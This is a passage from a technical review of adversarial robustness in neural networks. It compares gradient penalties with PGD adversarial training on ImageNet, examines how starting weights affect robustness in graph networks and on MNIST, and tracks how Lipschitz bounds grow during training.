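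Yet the penalties worked on ReLU networks in the 2019 experiment, plausibly because its attack and images were smaller. The ImageNet attack is about three times larger per pixel, and √d is seven times larger, so by the √d law the attack's first-order effect on an untrained network would be about 20 times larger. The penalty therefore has to shrink the gradient much more. Strong penalties also made training collapse, even in smooth networks, unless it used an adaptive method such as Adam and started with a small learning rate. This may have contributed to the earlier failures on large images.

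#### Small at the image, larger nearby

The gradients of the penalized and PGD-trained Swin networks both have an average ℓ2 norm of 0.31 at test images, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. But the PGD-trained network is 4.5 points more accurate under attack, so this average norm no longer determines vulnerability as closely as it did in 2019.

The difference appears between the image and its perturbed version, where the gradient's ℓ1 norm rises in both networks but faster in the penalized one. Curvature relative to the gradient also increases more in the penalized network. In a test with random perturbations of up to 4/255, the penalized network deviated from linearity about twice as much on average as the PGD-trained one. PGD training minimizes the loss at the perturbed image, whereas the penalty applies only to the gradient at the original image.

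Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied the penalty at PGD-perturbed images. They started from the PGD-trained network, which had 56.1% accuracy under attack, and reached 56.5% after one more epoch of training. The result therefore does not show that a penalty at perturbed images would close the gap by itself.

One-step adversarial training did worse than the gradient penalty at this scale, although the two methods agree to first order and gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-10. After 57 epochs, a Swin network trained on fast-gradient-sign examples with random starts classified 52% of images correctly under that attack but only 9.8% under a 100-step PGD attack. The penalized network did not collapse in this way, so the two methods differ under large attacks.

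The penalty also greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around each image, lowering the average largest second derivative from about a million to 0.8. The experiment is strong evidence that an objective based on the gradient can produce robustness, but it does not show how much of the robustness comes from the smaller gradient and how much from the lower curvature.

Another intervention changed the gradient's direction. Ordinarily trained networks tended to have larger gradients in flat parts of the image, while robust networks had larger gradients along edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its logit gradients with a map of each image's edges. It classified 35.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with zero for the ordinary network. The training objective didn't constrain the gradient's length, so the length may have fallen as a side effect.

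All the main ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and used one image size. Their results are evidence about whether large gradients cause vulnerability, but not about whether those gradients come from random initialization.

### Changing the starting weights

In some two-layer networks, smaller starting weights reduce the gradient that remains after training. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues looked for such an effect in several kinds of network in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), and derived a bound on how much an attack can change the output after t epochs of training.

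#### A bound that grows with training time

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. If the activation function never increases distances, an ℓ2 attack of size ε changes the output by at most ε times the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices.

To bound these norms, Ennadir and colleagues assume that gradient descent approaches weights W_* and that the loss is smooth enough for the size of each update to be at most the distance to W_*. One update then gives

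‖W_(t+1)‖ ≤ 2‖W_t‖ + ‖W_*‖.

Repeating this from the starting weights W₀, with one update per epoch, leads to a bound on the output change of

ε·∏(2^t·‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1)·‖W_*‖),

where the product runs over the layers. Smaller starting weights and fewer epochs both reduce the bound.

That does not show that they reduce vulnerability. The paper's graph experiments run for 300 epochs, by which point 2^t is about 2×10^90. The paper notes that a small learning rate makes the factor grow almost linearly, but this approximation holds only while the learning rate times the number of epochs is also small relative to the loss's smoothness. More fundamentally, the bound keeps growing even if the weights reach W_* and stop changing.

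If the loss is instead strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, Ennadir and colleagues show that the contribution of the starting weights W₀ shrinks with every epoch and eventually becomes irrelevant. Deep networks' losses are not strongly convex in their weights, so theory alone does not show which case is closer to practice. Both bounds also apply to the raw output rather than the label.

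#### Experiments on graphs and digits

Most of the experiments use graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker could add or remove links, with the number of changes set at 10% to 40% of the number of links in the graph. They ran each experiment ten times.

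Networks that started with larger Gaussian weights lost more accuracy under attack. At larger attack budgets, such as 30% and 40%, the choice of starting variance made a difference of 5 to 15 points. Scaling up uniform or orthogonal starting weights had a similar effect. During training, accuracy under attack rose and then declined, while accuracy without attack levelled off. This resembles the late rise in vulnerability on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

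The largest effect was in an ordinary neural network trained on MNIST digits. Ennadir and colleagues compared uniform, orthogonal, Xavier and Kaiming (He) initialization. Under a PGD attack of size 0.1, accuracy differed by about 60 points between the best and worst initializations, although their abstract gives the largest gap as 50%.

The networks reportedly had similar accuracy without an attack, but the experiments did not hold it equal by design. Some graph experiments adjusted for differences by measuring the drop from each network's own clean accuracy, but this does not equalize training progress. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, networks with different starting scales may have different losses and confidence even when their accuracy matches. The MNIST attack also took steps of 0.1, as large as the whole budget at which the 60-point gap appeared. Smaller steps might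 have found more adversarial examples in the networks that looked robust.

The graph results show that the starting scale can matter after training, but rewiring citations is very different from making tiny changes to many pixels. The MNIST experiment is more relevant, and its gap may come from input directions that the training data never uses. Some pixels near the border are black in every training digit, so if black is coded as zero, the first-layer weights attached to them keep their starting values. Repeating the attack with those pixels held fixed would test this explanation. If the gap remained, these pixels could not account for most of it.

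These experiments also keep the number of pixels fixed, so even a large effect of initialization on robustness is not evidence that the √d growth persists after training.

### How much the gradient grows during training

One can also measure how far training moves the gradient from its initial size. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* tracks two bounds on the Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 perturbations. The lower bound is the largest gradient norm on the training data, where the gradient is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits. The upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Both rose by large factors during training in fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D.

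| Hidden-layer width | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Even 65,536 neurons per layer did not prevent a 40-fold increase, so width alone does not justify the assumption of lazy training.

The steady growth of the logits under cross-entropy training cannot be the only reason the bounds rose, because they also rose in networks trained to minimize squared error, which pulls the outputs towards fixed targets.

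The same paper reports similar trends for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For the ResNet-50, the upper bound was already about 10^27 at initialization, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Ennadir and colleagues' bound starts from the same product of spectral norms, so it is probably just as loose for deep networks.

The lower bound is probably much closer to the largest gradient near real images. The researchers took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradient norms in a ResNet-18 and blended them into a million new inputs. The gradient norms on these blends were typically less than twice as large as on the original images. The experiment did not test inputs far from the data, where the gradient could be larger.

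The final size also depends on the labels and the network's width. When the researchers shuffled a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels, the lower bound first rose and then fell. They attribute the rise to the network fitting the false labels and the fall to it running out of capacity to do so. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the bounds rose as convolutional networks became wide enough to fit the training data, then fell as the networks became wider still. Under He initialization, neither labels nor width affects the average squared gradient of a logit at a given image, so these differences come from training.

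The gradient can grow a lot during training without contradicting the √d law. If training multiplied the ℓ1 norm by 40 at every image size, the norm would still grow like √d. It would grow faster than √d if that factor rose with image size, and slower if the factor fell. The Lipschitz experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure ℓ2 norms and do not compare the same task at different input sizes.
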